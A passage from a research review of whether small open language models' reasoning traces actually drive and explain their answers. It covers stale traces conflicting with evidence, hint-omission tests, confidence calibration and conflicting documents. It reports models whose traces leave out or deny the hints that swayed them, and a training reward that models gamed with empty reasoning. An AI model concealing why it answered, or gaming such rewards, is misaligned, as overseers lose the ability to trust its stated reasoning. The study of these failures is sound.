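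The second was to add CIR or SR to the reward. This raised both measures but left accuracy about the same as with the outcome reward alone. So a model can learn to depend more on its written reasoning without choosing better answers. KCR's consistency reward is a weaker check than CIR because it tests only whether the trace resembles the side the model chose, not whether the trace affected the choice.

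Even CIR can reward empty reasoning, because a nonsensical trace can still determine the answer. In one task, the model had to find the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. After training with the CIR reward, it made up two long lists of numbers and gave 557 as its answer.

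## Whether the final answer follows the reasoning or the evidence

A reasoning trace can influence the final answer too much as well as too little. If a written comparison reaches the wrong conclusion, or a document changes after the model has read it, the model should go back to the evidence. Small open models often don't, and whether they do depends heavily on how the final prompt is arranged.

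### Tests that change the trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced most of the tests that researchers now use. They took traces that a model had already written, altered them, and checked whether the answer changed. They tried four alterations:

- cutting the trace off after each sentence and asking for the answer at that point;
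- putting a mistake into one sentence and letting the model continue from there;
- rewording the trace;
- replacing the whole trace with rows of dots.

The main model was closed, had 175 billion parameters, and was tested on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Removing the trace changed more than 60% of the answers on algebra problems but less than 10% on three sets of easier science questions. Replacing the trace with dots did not improve accuracy, and reworded traces did about as well as the originals, so the benefit of the traces seemed to come from their content.

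Even in this first study, how much a model depended on its trace was a poor predictor of how much the trace helped. Answers to a set of logic questions depended on the trace more than answers to any other task except algebra, yet the trace raised accuracy on them by only 1 point.

Lanham and colleagues also found that on seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's, which might mean that smaller models reason more faithfully. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the measurement on three families of open models and corrected it for each model's habit of picking certain answer letters. The corrected score followed accuracy closely (R² = 0.74), so it may measure little more than how good a model is at the task.

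Another weakness of cutting a trace short is that it removes information along with reasoning, so a changed answer may just be a guess by a model that has lost the facts it needed. The CIR measure of Yu and colleagues has the same problem. *CRoS* (2026) reports that when such a test was used as a training reward, models learned to write less informative traces, and only 27% to 30% of those traces explicitly derived the final answer.

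Swapping in a different complete trace avoids this problem, because the model still has a full set of reasons and a conclusion. If the new trace and the documents support different answers, the swap also shows whether the model follows the trace or the documents.

### Two versions of the evidence, two traces

In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) test whether a model's final answer follows its reasoning or the evidence. One of their questions depends on where the comedian Jimmy Fallon was born. The original evidence, E₀, gives his real birthplace, and an edited version, E₁, gives a different one. The model reads each version separately and writes a reasoning trace from it, r₀ from E₀ and r₁ from E₁. They then pair each version of the evidence with each trace and ask for a final answer.

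| Evidence in the final prompt | Trace in the final prompt | Answer if the model follows the evidence | Answer if it follows the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| E₀ | r₀ | original birthplace | original birthplace |
| E₁ | r₁ | edited birthplace | edited birthplace |
| E₀ | r₁ | original birthplace | edited birthplace |
| E₁ | r₀ | edited birthplace | original birthplace |

In the last two rows the trace is *stale*, meaning the model wrote it from evidence that has since changed. This could also happen to an assistant that reasons about the library's opening hours and then receives a corrected page.

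The researchers asked for the final answer in two ways. In *continuation*, they gave the model a prompt with the question and current evidence, put the stored trace in the model's own thinking block, where it normally reasons, and closed the block. The model then wrote a short answer. In a *separate answer call*, they sent the model a new request with thinking mode off. The user message contained the question, the trace and the evidence, in that order, and asked for a short answer. Neither method left room for further reasoning.

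Given the original evidence and the stale trace r₁, Gemma4-E4B repeated the edited birthplace when continuing the trace. In a separate call with the same trace and evidence, it gave the original birthplace.

Li and colleagues made 683 such pairs from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue. Questions in both datasets require facts from several paragraphs, but MuSiQue's are harder. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, proposed each false answer and then checked that each version of the evidence led to the intended answer. At first the evidence contained only the paragraphs needed to answer the question.

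### Equal benefit, unequal deference

The table compares the two methods for three small open models. The first two columns of figures show how many points of accuracy each model lost without its trace when the trace and the evidence agreed. The last two show how often the model followed the current evidence when it conflicted with the trace.

| Model and dataset | Loss without trace, continuation | Loss without trace, separate call | Follows evidence, continuation | Follows evidence, separate call |
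|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 4.7 | 4.7 | 24.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 5.2 | 8.3 | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 6.6 | 3.7 | 14.1% | 60.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 14.4 | 19.0 | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 14.1 | 9.6 | 10.7% | 40.7% |

The benefit of the trace differed between the methods by at most 4.7 points, and neither method was consistently ahead. The share of answers that followed the evidence differed by 29.9 to 60.6 points. Under continuation, most answers that did not follow the evidence repeated the stale conclusion. On HotpotQA, these repeats made up 69% to 78% of all answers.

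A test that only removes the trace would not have shown whether a model's answer follows the trace or the evidence. Suppose one model copies the conclusion of any trace it receives, while another reads the evidence and uses the trace only to find the right sentence. Removing a good trace might lower both models' accuracy from 95% to 90%. Given a stale trace, however, the first model would almost never follow the evidence, while the second almost always would.

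The separate call's result did not come from ignoring good traces. When trace and evidence agreed, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma4-E4B were at most 1.9 points less accurate with the separate call than under continuation, and Qwen3-14B was more accurate (93.7% against 87.1% on HotpotQA).

Memory had some influence. In separate calls on HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B followed the evidence in 72.7% of conflicts when the evidence was original and 47.5% when it was edited. The model may have known the original answer, or the edited text may still have contained hints of it. Either could make a stale trace with the original answer more persuasive. But for every model and dataset, the separate call increased how often the model followed the evidence by at least 25 percentage points, whether the evidence was original or edited, so memory can't explain the gap between the methods.

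Li and colleagues removed each trace by replacing it with the words "REASONING MASKED" in brackets, which is unusual text for a reasoning trace. The losses in the table therefore don't measure the gain over a direct answer, as the earlier results did. In a related test on ordinary HotpotQA questions, Qwen3-4B scored 41.8% with this placeholder and 37.9% with nothing in its place, so part of the loss depends on what replaces the trace.

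### Size, distractors and order

Larger models were a little better at following the evidence. On the HotpotQA pairs that all four Qwen3 models could be tested on, the share following the evidence under continuation rose from 8.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model to 21.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model. On MuSiQue, it rose from 4.3% to 18.6%. Both increases are less than half of what Qwen3-14B gained from a separate call.

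Irrelevant paragraphs made separate calls less effective. When Li and colleagues put the datasets' original distractors back into the prompt, the rate at which Qwen3-14B followed the evidence on HotpotQA fell from 60.1% to 45.5%, while Gemma4-E4B's rate hardly changed. On MuSiQue, the rate fell from 62.1% to 41.3% for gpt-oss-20b and from 40.7% to 25.3% for Qwen3-14B, and both models then followed the stale trace more often than the evidence. Search results usually include irrelevant text, so these lower figures are probably closer to what a deployed system would achieve.

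The two methods differ in where the trace is placed, which instruction the model receives, and whether the trace or the evidence comes last. To isolate the effect of each difference, the researchers changed one at a time in the separate call. The table shows how often each model followed the evidence on HotpotQA, in percent.

| Model | Continuation | Separate call, trace last | Separate call, evidence last | Evidence last, trace labelled as the model's own |
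|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0 | 70.8 | 78.0 | 81.2 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6 | 37.8 | 74.2 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1 | 28.8 | 60.1 | 66.2 |

For Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-14B, moving the trace to the end removed 60% to 91% of the advantage of a separate call across the two datasets. Much of these models' apparent tendency to follow earlier reasoning is therefore a bias toward whatever they read last, similar to the position biases that models show between passages. Order mattered less for gpt-oss-20b. Most of its gap came from the thinking block and the instruction, which the researchers changed together.

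Telling a model that the trace was its own earlier reasoning made it follow the evidence slightly more. This is a useful check on a similar result by Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, who put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. Tsui defines a *blind spot* as

1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message).

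A model that corrected 80% of errors in the user's message but 28% in its own reply would have a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Tsui could not vary the speaker and the position of the error independently, so position may account for some of this figure.

Tsui's results also suggest that a fresh call would catch few of a model's real mistakes. Most of the errors in the benchmark were planted. When models were given their own real errors, presented as someone else's, they caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The stale traces of Li and colleagues are easier to correct because the evidence contains the right answer.

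### The last line of the trace

Li and colleagues next tested which part of a trace the answer depends on. They gave two Qwen3 models all the paragraphs and different pieces of the models' own traces, under continuation. Scores are exact-match percentages on 2,000 questions from each dataset.

| Trace given | Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
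| Whole trace | 48.0 | 53.1 | 29.9 | 35.9 |
| Last line only | 46.0 | 52.2 | 30.0 | 34.7 |
| Everything except the last line | 42.1 | 50.2 | 21.4 | 32.2 |
| No trace (placeholder) | 41.8 | 43.7 | 18.2 | 25.6 |
| A trace from another question | 7.2 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The last line of the trace alone scored within 2 points of the whole trace in every case. Without that line, the rest of the trace gave Qwen3-4B almost no benefit on HotpotQA. Qwen3-14B still got about two thirds of the benefit from the other lines, perhaps because its earlier steps often contained the answer too.

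A list of the relevant sentences, cut to the length of the trace, worked about as well as the trace on HotpotQA and scored 2 to 3 points higher on MuSiQue. The researchers picked those sentences using the dataset's labels, which a real system wouldn't have. Still, the result suggests that the final stage mainly needs the right facts in a short form, and that the argument connecting them adds little.

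When the researchers replaced the correct answer in a reasoning trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph, four Qwen3 models got 40% to 64% of previously correct answers wrong, even though the full evidence was still in the prompt. Deleting the step that most resembled a supporting sentence made 5% to 16% of them wrong.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) found the same pattern in arithmetic. Qwen2.5-3B was right on 95% of problems when the steps were wrong and the answer line was correct, and on 40% when the steps were correct and the answer line was wrong. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 99% and 35%.

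Increasing model size nearly eliminated the error here, unlike in the experiments with stale evidence. Qwen2.5-32B followed the wrong line in 1% of cases, whereas Qwen3-32B repeated the stale conclusion in 65.6% of HotpotQA conflicts. The difference may be because Garcia's traces contradicted themselves, so a capable model could redo the sum from the correct steps. A stale trace is internally consistent, so the model has to return to the documents to find the error.

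Garcia's results also show how easily a corruption test can mislead. Corrupting the last third of each trace lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points. After Garcia removed the sentence that stated the answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. A researcher who ran only the first version might have concluded that the last steps of the calculation mattered most.

The steps may still have been useful when the model wrote them. Garcia found that models had settled on an answer early in the trace in less than 5% of cases, so the steps may well have produced the last line that the model then copied as its final answer. The experiments on evidence quality also suggest this, since better evidence helped most while the model was still reasoning. On MuSiQue, Qwen3-8B scored 35.0% with all the paragraphs throughout, 39.5% when the distractors were removed after it had written its trace,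 and 47.0% when they were removed before it began.

Steps also matter more on some tasks than others. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that corrupting one kind of step changed accuracy by 0.2 points on average but lowered it by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles in which each step depends closely on the ones before.

So a trace can pass the usual test for not being decorative, that removing or changing it changes the answer, even when most of its steps contribute little beyond the conclusion. That conclusion can then keep the model from correcting itself. A model *uses* a trace when its answer is better or different because of it, and *defers* to a trace when it repeats the trace's conclusion even though the evidence contradicts it. The three models did both under continuation. In separate calls, they used the trace about as much but deferred to it far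 less.

### Checking the trace or reasoning again

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to check its reasoning, which Li and colleagues tried with Qwen3-14B under continuation. Their Verify instruction warned that the reasoning might be outdated and told the model to check each step against the evidence, answering from the evidence if the two disagreed. In a second method, Re-reason, the model reasoned from the beginning about the current evidence, with the stale trace included as earlier notes that might be wrong.

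| Method, on 638 HotpotQA pairs | Follows trace | Follows evidence | Tokens written per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 72.2% | 14.1% | 76.8 |
| Verify | 73.6% | 12.9% | 77.0 |
| Re-reason | 4.4% | 86.6% | 145.4 |

The token counts include the original trace, which averaged 68.1 tokens, so the model wrote about nine tokens after the Verify instruction. The instruction failed completely, but nine tokens leave room for an answer and not for a written check.

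Other experiments gave models room to reason, with mixed results. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models reason about a picture, then replaced it with a similar one that had a different answer and added a sentence such as "let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning. The models could then continue reasoning with no length limit. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was still 39.4 points lower than when it was given the second picture from the start. For a much larger open model, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 34.1%, but recovered to 85.4% when the user asked it in a new turn to look again. Room to reason is evidently not enough if the model continues from its old reasoning.

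An instruction can work when it comes with new information. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and other open models partway through a problem to tell them that some of its conditions had changed. Accuracy often dropped a lot, by up to 60% when the update came late. Adding a short prompt about how to treat the update eliminated the drop on two sets of mathematics questions and reduced it on harder mathematics and programming.

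Models also depart from a reasoning trace more often when they can write an explanation before answering. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) added an unsupported conclusion to the end of otherwise unchanged reasoning on difficult science questions. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 adopted that conclusion in 40.5% of cases when it had to answer immediately, and in 17.4% when it could explain first. A version of this model with further reinforcement learning followed altered conclusions less often overall, so how often a model follows the trace depends on its training as well as on the prompt. On easier factual questions, explaining first made little difference for the original distilled model.

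For a system whose documents may have changed, the choice is between a separate call and fresh reasoning. A separate call costs little extra writing, since its answers are as short as those under continuation, although the model has to read the evidence again. Re-reason added 68.6 tokens per answer. For Qwen3-14B on HotpotQA, the separate call was right in 93.7% of cases when the trace was up to date and 60.1% when it was stale. Re-reason scored 90.1% and 86.6%. If a share c of the traces is stale, the two methods are equally accurate when

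93.7(1 − c) + 60.1c = 90.1(1 − c) + 86.6c,

which gives a c of about 12%. The separate call is better below that share and Re-reason above it. On MuSiQue, where the separate call corrected fewer conflicts, the same calculation gives about 5%. Continuation was less accurate than a separate call whether or not the trace was stale.

The old notes seem to have added nothing to the fresh reasoning. When Qwen3-14B first reasoned about these pairs, without notes, it was right in 90.2% of cases, about as often as with correct notes and slightly more often than with stale ones. A system that will reason again might as well discard the old notes.

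### From stale traces to conflicting passages

The conflicts in these experiments are unusually clear-cut. Li and colleagues swapped one name or date for another, and they kept a pair only if each of the model's two traces stated its own answer and not the other. Between 382 and 642 of the 683 HotpotQA pairs passed this filter, depending on the model. A trace that ends in doubt might be easier to overrule than these. The tests that compared both methods covered only three models and two sets of English questions.

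Another of their experiments was closer to ordinary use because it didn't edit the evidence or select for clear conclusions. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b write traces from irrelevant paragraphs alone, then gave it the right ones. Among 1,578 HotpotQA questions that it had failed under both methods, the model used the new evidence to answer 4.1% correctly under continuation and 32.4% in a separate call. When it wrote a new trace from the right paragraphs, it answered about 50% correctly under either method. The advantage of a separate call and the larger advantage of reasoning again therefore don't depend on planted answers.

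In a crossed test, the current evidence supports one answer, so following the evidence is always right. In the two-passage task, the passages conflict, so both answers follow some of the evidence. The model also writes its trace from those same passages, so the trace isn't stale. A separate call might make the model less likely to keep its first choice, but that doesn't help if the comparison behind the choice was good.

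The conclusion's influence on the final answer probably does carry over. Once a written comparison ends by naming an answer, a small model will mostly repeat it, so asking the model to double-check just before its final answer is unlikely to correct a bad comparison. Any improvement has to come earlier, while the model is still comparing the passages.

A researcher could adapt the crossed design to test this directly. The test would use pairs in which the more recent passage is right, plus a second version of each pair with the dates swapped, so that the other answer becomes correct. The model would write a comparison of each version, then answer the question given each comparison with each version of the passages. If the model still uses the dates when it answers, its choice would change when the dates change, whichever comparison it received.

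## Whether the written reasoning reports why the model chose

A trace can determine a model's answer and still be unfaithful, for example if it gives a page's date as the reason when the model favoured the page for its position. Removing or swapping the trace might then change the answer, but a reader would not learn the real cause from it. Researchers test for this by planting a known influence in the prompt and checking whether the trace mentions it, or by comparing the reasoning a model writes for opposite answers. Small open models usually don't mention a planted influence, although researchers dispute whether that makes the reasoning unfaithful. The main comparison of reasoning for opposite answers covers only larger and closed models.

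### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts with an added feature that pointed towards a particular answer. The models moved towards that answer, but their written reasoning didn't mention the feature. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later cases in which reasoning models used a hint but wrote that they had seen none.

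Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this kind of test on three small open models, Llama 3-8B, Llama 3.2-3B and Gemma 3 4B:

1. The model reasons in writing and answers a question.
2. The researchers pick one of the other answers at random and add a hint in its favour.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, another model judges whether the new trace mentions the hint.

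One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured the answer. Another gave the answer in the prompt's metadata, and a third marked it with black squares. On each of three sets of questions, the trace left out the hint in at least 80% of the switches. With the metadata and black-square hints, the trace left it out in nearly all of them.

The judge found only 31% of the mentions, and only 36% of the traces it flagged contained one, but these errors nearly cancel in the overall rate. For example, if the judge flags 20% of traces, it is right about 7.2% of all traces. Those are 31% of the traces that contain a mention, so the true share is about 23%.

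### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava accept that the traces leave out the hint, but they argue that this makes the traces incomplete, not necessarily unfaithful, because a short summary of a very large computation has to omit something. They used other tests to check whether the traces still had a real connection to the answer.

Replacing the written reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings. Replacing it with black squares changed the answer in 60% of cases for Llama 3.2-3B. In another test, models were trained to unlearn a single reasoning step and then answered without writing out their reasoning. For Llama 3.2-3B, at least half of the reasoning traces that could be tested contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

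Their most informative test separates two ways a hint can affect an answer. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, given a prompt and a trace. The old trace comes from the prompt without the hint, and the new trace comes from the prompt with it.

direct effect = p(hint, old trace) − p(no hint, old trace)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new trace) − p(no hint, old trace)

In an invented example, the hinted answer has a probability of 5% with no hint and the old trace. Adding the hint alone raises it to 25%, and using the new trace alone raises it to 45%. The direct effect is therefore 20 percentage points, and the indirect effect is 40. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces didn't mention the professor.

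Part of the hint's influence on the answer therefore passed through these traces. But a trace that gives false reasons for the hinted answer would also have a large indirect effect, and it would mislead its reader. Someone who wants to know whether a model chose a passage for its date or its position needs a trace that names the cause. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that failing to mention the hint doesn't prove a trace unfaithful. Their evidence supports that claim, but it doesn't show that the traces are good explanations.

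Their argument from repeated sampling is weaker. They had each model write 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor's hint, that chance was close to 90% at k = 16. They take its increase with k as a sign that single traces are incomplete. However, if each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 traces would mention it 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, of the time. The chance would increase with k for any single-trace rate above zero, and a user normally reads only one trace.

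More samples hardly helped with the metadata or black-square hints, so these small models sometimes report a person's opinion but almost never a formatting cue. The position of a passage is probably more like a formatting cue, so a trace is unlikely to mention it.

A trace may be hard to check even when it is really connected to the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model look for security flaws in code. Removing an activation pattern linked to one reasoning step changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while removing random patterns changed 5 to 11. But a jury of three closed models graded the analyses correctly only 42% of the time, even though it had the trace and the reference answer. Grading every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time.

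### Similar reasoning for opposite answers

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested reasoning about conflicts with memory using 200 questions from PopQA, half about the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views and half about those with the fewest. Each question came with a false answer of the right type, such as another real director for a question about who directed a film.

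The eight models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice each, once with thinking mode on and once with it off. The other four were GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1. None is a small open model. Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o are closed, and the Llama and DeepSeek models are open but far larger.

There were four prompt conditions:

- **C1 and C2.** The conversation contains the model's earlier answer. The user then reports a source that gives the false answer and asks the model to think step by step. C1 covers the famous subjects and C2 the obscure ones.
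- **C3.** The model must answer only from the document.
- **C4.** The model must answer from its own knowledge, and the prompt warns that the document may contain errors.

The main comparison is between C2 and C4 on the obscure questions. In 71 pairs of replies, the same model followed the false document under one prompt and answered correctly under the other. These made up 19.6% of the usable pairs, which implies that about 360 of the 800 possible pairs were usable. The rest were unusable because at least one reply gave neither answer clearly.

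To compare two traces, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", used an embedding model to turn each trace into a vector, and measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Traces about different questions had an average similarity of 0.140. Traces about the same question scored 0.817 when their answers matched and 0.784, or 96% as much, when their answers were opposite.

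One question asks for the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, and the false document says he is a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 partly accepted this under C2 and rejected it under C4. The two traces have a similarity of 0.916, and both describe a Japanese amateur astronomer who discovered Comet Ikeya-Seki in 1965 and was also a guitarist or guitar teacher. Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of a trace presents the model's knowledge of the subject, whichever answer it gives, and that only a small part of the wording justifies the choice.

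### What the similarity score can miss

In the Seki example, the small part of the text that differs between the traces contains the decisive step. The reason given in the C2 trace is that another man of the same name might be a politician, while the reason in the C4 trace is that the claim doesn't fit the model's knowledge. Each reason supports its trace's answer but takes up one sentence among several facts that both traces share. In a comparison of two library pages, changing a single date could correctly reverse the conclusion and leave almost every other word the same.

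The score also lacks a useful lower limit. The 0.140 comes from traces about different questions, which share almost no content. Two traces that covered the same subject but gave different reasons could well score close to 0.784, so "96% of the similarity" doesn't mean that 96% of the reasoning stayed the same.

The different instructions are an even bigger problem, because a model asked to consider a new source and a model asked to rely on its own knowledge can properly reach opposite answers from the same facts. In an earlier study by the same author, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), five large or closed models followed a false document almost every time when told to use only the document, but 6% to 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. If the instruction caused the flip, one would expect the summary of the facts to stay the same.

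The results for individual models are based on very few pairs. A negative difference in the table means that traces for opposite answers were less similar than traces for the same answer.

| Model | Pairs with opposite answers | Difference in similarity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | −0.132 | −0.19 to −0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 10 | −0.057 | −0.11 to −0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 13 | −0.031 | −0.10 to +0.03 |
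| DeepSeek V3 | 10 | −0.036 | −0.11 to +0.03 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 | −0.061 | −0.19 to +0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking off | 10 | +0.030 | −0.01 to +0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking on | 7 | +0.026 | −0.01 to +0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6 | +0.047 | −0.01 to +0.10 |

Only GPT-4o's reasoning reliably changed with its answer. With thinking off, Gemini's interval just excludes zero, but a permutation test gave p = 0.12. GPT-4o's 12 pairs account for about two thirds of the overall difference between 0.817 and 0.784. Results for models with only three to seven pairs are weak evidence for or against such a change.

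The finding hasn't been tested on small open models. The method would also work less well on the two-passage task, because any two comparisons of the same passages will restate much of the same text. A better test would keep the instructions fixed and swap only the order of the passages. Han and colleagues found that such swaps can change small open models' answers, but the models they tested wrote no reasoning. If a model writes a comparison and chooses one passage for its date, but chooses the other for its sources after the swap, its stated reasons can't fully explain the choice.

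### Stated confidence as a signal

Jeripity Venkata also had each model rate its confidence from 1 to 5 after its reasoning and before its final answer. On obscure questions, the ratings were slightly higher when the model had known the fact before it saw a document (r = 0.134), but this prior knowledge accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the ratings. The subject's fame had no such relationship with confidence on these questions.

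The confidence ratings also predicted the models' choices. Under C2, each additional point of confidence was associated with about 38% lower odds of following the false document. Claude's ratings had almost no relationship with its choices across all conditions, but a strong one (r = −0.587) on obscure questions under C2 and C4. The models gave their ratings after the reasoning, so the ratings may partly reflect what the models had just written.

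Jeripity Venkata recommends monitoring a model's confidence instead of its argument. That is poor advice for many small open models, because they almost always report near-certainty. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested seven, and six gave a confidence of at least 95% on more than 87% of the questions with a readable rating.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) examined Gemma 3 4B more closely. The model gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions and answered 57.2% of them correctly. The study used AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemma's stated confidence scored 0.554, while a simple classifier using its activations scored up to 0.837. The activations evidently contained information about the model's accuracy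 that its stated confidence didn't convey.

Cacioli then trained Gemma to state a confidence based on how often it was right in ten attempts. The planned version failed. A second, exploratory version raised the AUROC to 0.774, but the model now almost always stated either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy fell to 49.7%.

Not every small open model has this problem. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) used the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. On trivia questions, gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence scored 0.120, close to the 0.103 of a classifier that used its activations. Qwen3-8B's stated confidence scored 0.246, compared with 0.116 for the classifier.

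Those tests had no conflicting passages. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, had two 8-billion-parameter open models reason step by step from a correct passage, either alone or with two passages that contradicted it. The models stated about the same confidence in both cases, but it matched their accuracy much less well when the contradicting passages were included. A reader would therefore get no warning from the confidence score when the sources disagree.

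Training on about 2,000 examples, in which the model judged the passages before answering, reduced the mismatch. But the training teaches models to rely on memory when passages conflict, so it helps little with facts they never learned.

### Right answers without the required facts

Another way to check a trace is to look for the facts that the answer depends on. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called TRACK. Its 1,500 questions are split equally between Wikipedia facts, programming and mathematics, and each requires several smaller facts. To say where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born, for example, a model needs to know who the prime minister is, who the spouse is, and where that person was born.

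The researchers first asked each model about every small fact ten times. They counted a fact as unknown if the correct answer wasn't the most common one. Then they asked the full question, once without help and once with the unknown facts in the prompt, and scored the replies in three ways:

- **Answer Pass** means that the final answer is correct.
- **Full Knowledge Entailment** means that the written reasoning states or implies every required fact, as judged by the closed model GPT-5-mini.
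- **Holistic Pass** requires both.

A model that starts from a former prime minister might still name the right birthplace by luck, and it would then get an Answer Pass but not a Holistic Pass. The table shows results in percent on the Wikipedia questions, first without the missing facts and then with them.

| Model | Answer Pass | Full Knowledge Entailment | Holistic Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6.1 → 7.6 | 0.9 → 1.0 | 0.9 → 1.1 |
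| Llama 3.2-3B | 23.1 → 23.3 | 5.6 → 7.8 | 5.3 → 7.3 |
| Llama 3.2-11B | 32.6 → 34.0 | 12.9 → 13.2 | 12.5 → 13.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1 → 90.9 | 4.5 → 87.2 | 4.5 → 83.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.2 → 94.1 | 8.1 → 82.6 | 7.7 → 80.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.8 → 91.6 | 10.5 → 78.9 | 10.3 → 77.7 |

(One Holistic Pass score is slightly above the matching entailment score, which the definitions rule out, so the decimals aren't exact.)

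Supplying the correct facts greatly improved the Qwen models' results but left the Llama models' almost unchanged. Size can't explain this difference, since the smallest Qwen model far outscored the largest Llama. Even with the facts in the prompt, only about 39% of Llama 3.2-11B's right answers came with reasoning that covered every required fact, compared with 85% for Qwen3-8B.

On programming and mathematics, the supplied facts raised or lowered the six models' Holistic Pass scores by at most 3.5 points. The drops were too small to distinguish from chance, although Feng and colleagues emphasise that correct facts can make performance worse. Irrelevant facts clearly lowered scores. When the prompt combined the missing facts for 500 Wikipedia questions, Qwen3-1.7B's Holistic Pass score fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, and Qwen3-8B's from 77.7% to 51.5%.

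However, reasoning that omits a fact isn't always bad. With the facts supplied and longer thinking turned on, Qwen3-1.7B's Answer Pass score on mathematics rose from 57.6% to 75.6%, while its Holistic Pass score fell from 49.2% to 7.1%. The published scores imply that its answers were right about 37% of the time when the reasoning covered every fact and 85% of the time when it left any out. The longer thinking evidently helped the model in ways the check didn't measure.

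Some of the required facts may also be unnecessary. On average, two judge models rated 88% of them necessary. If the other 12% were spread at random, about 40% of questions with four required facts would include at least one that a good answer could skip (1 − 0.88⁴).

Full Knowledge Entailment checks whether the trace contains the right facts, so it can't show whether those facts determined the answer. TRACK's conflicts are also easier than those in the two-passage task, because the supplied facts are always correct and nothing else in the prompt contradicts them.

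### Choosing a document without mentioning the conflict

A model given two conflicting documents can also give one document's answer without mentioning the other. Assefa and Cho (2026) studied this in *Hidden Commitment*, using Qwen3.5-0.8B and Gemma 3 1B, which are at or just below the bottom of the small-model range. In one example, the first document dates the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the second dates it to 1989. Qwen was told to describe any disagreement, but it only answered 1989.

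With an ordinary prompt, Qwen acknowledged the conflict in 10.9% of its answers. When asked to report any conflict, it did so in 35.3%, including 22.4% in which it also declined to choose. Another 47% gave one side without comment, and most of the rest were cut off. Gemma acknowledged the conflict in only about 10% of its answers when asked to report it.

Assefa and Cho could tell from Qwen's activations which document it was answering from, even when the answer didn't mention the conflict. They averaged the activations for answers from each document and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. Adding that direction while the model wrote raised the share of answers from document 2 from 51.5% to 74.7%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 32.2%. Random directions made almost no difference. This is a preference shift, because the direction favours one document whether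 or not that document is true.

Whether Qwen mentioned the conflict depended on a different direction in a later layer. The test of steering along this direction used 109 questions that Qwen couldn't answer from memory and had answered one-sidedly despite being asked to report conflicts. The strongest version of the steering, which added a second direction to discourage one-sided answers, made Qwen acknowledge the conflict in 46 cases. In 27 of those it took neither side, and 56 of the 109 answers remained one-sided. In the Pokémon example, steering made Qwen give both dates and say that the documents couldn't settle the question, which is more informative but still not the correct answer.

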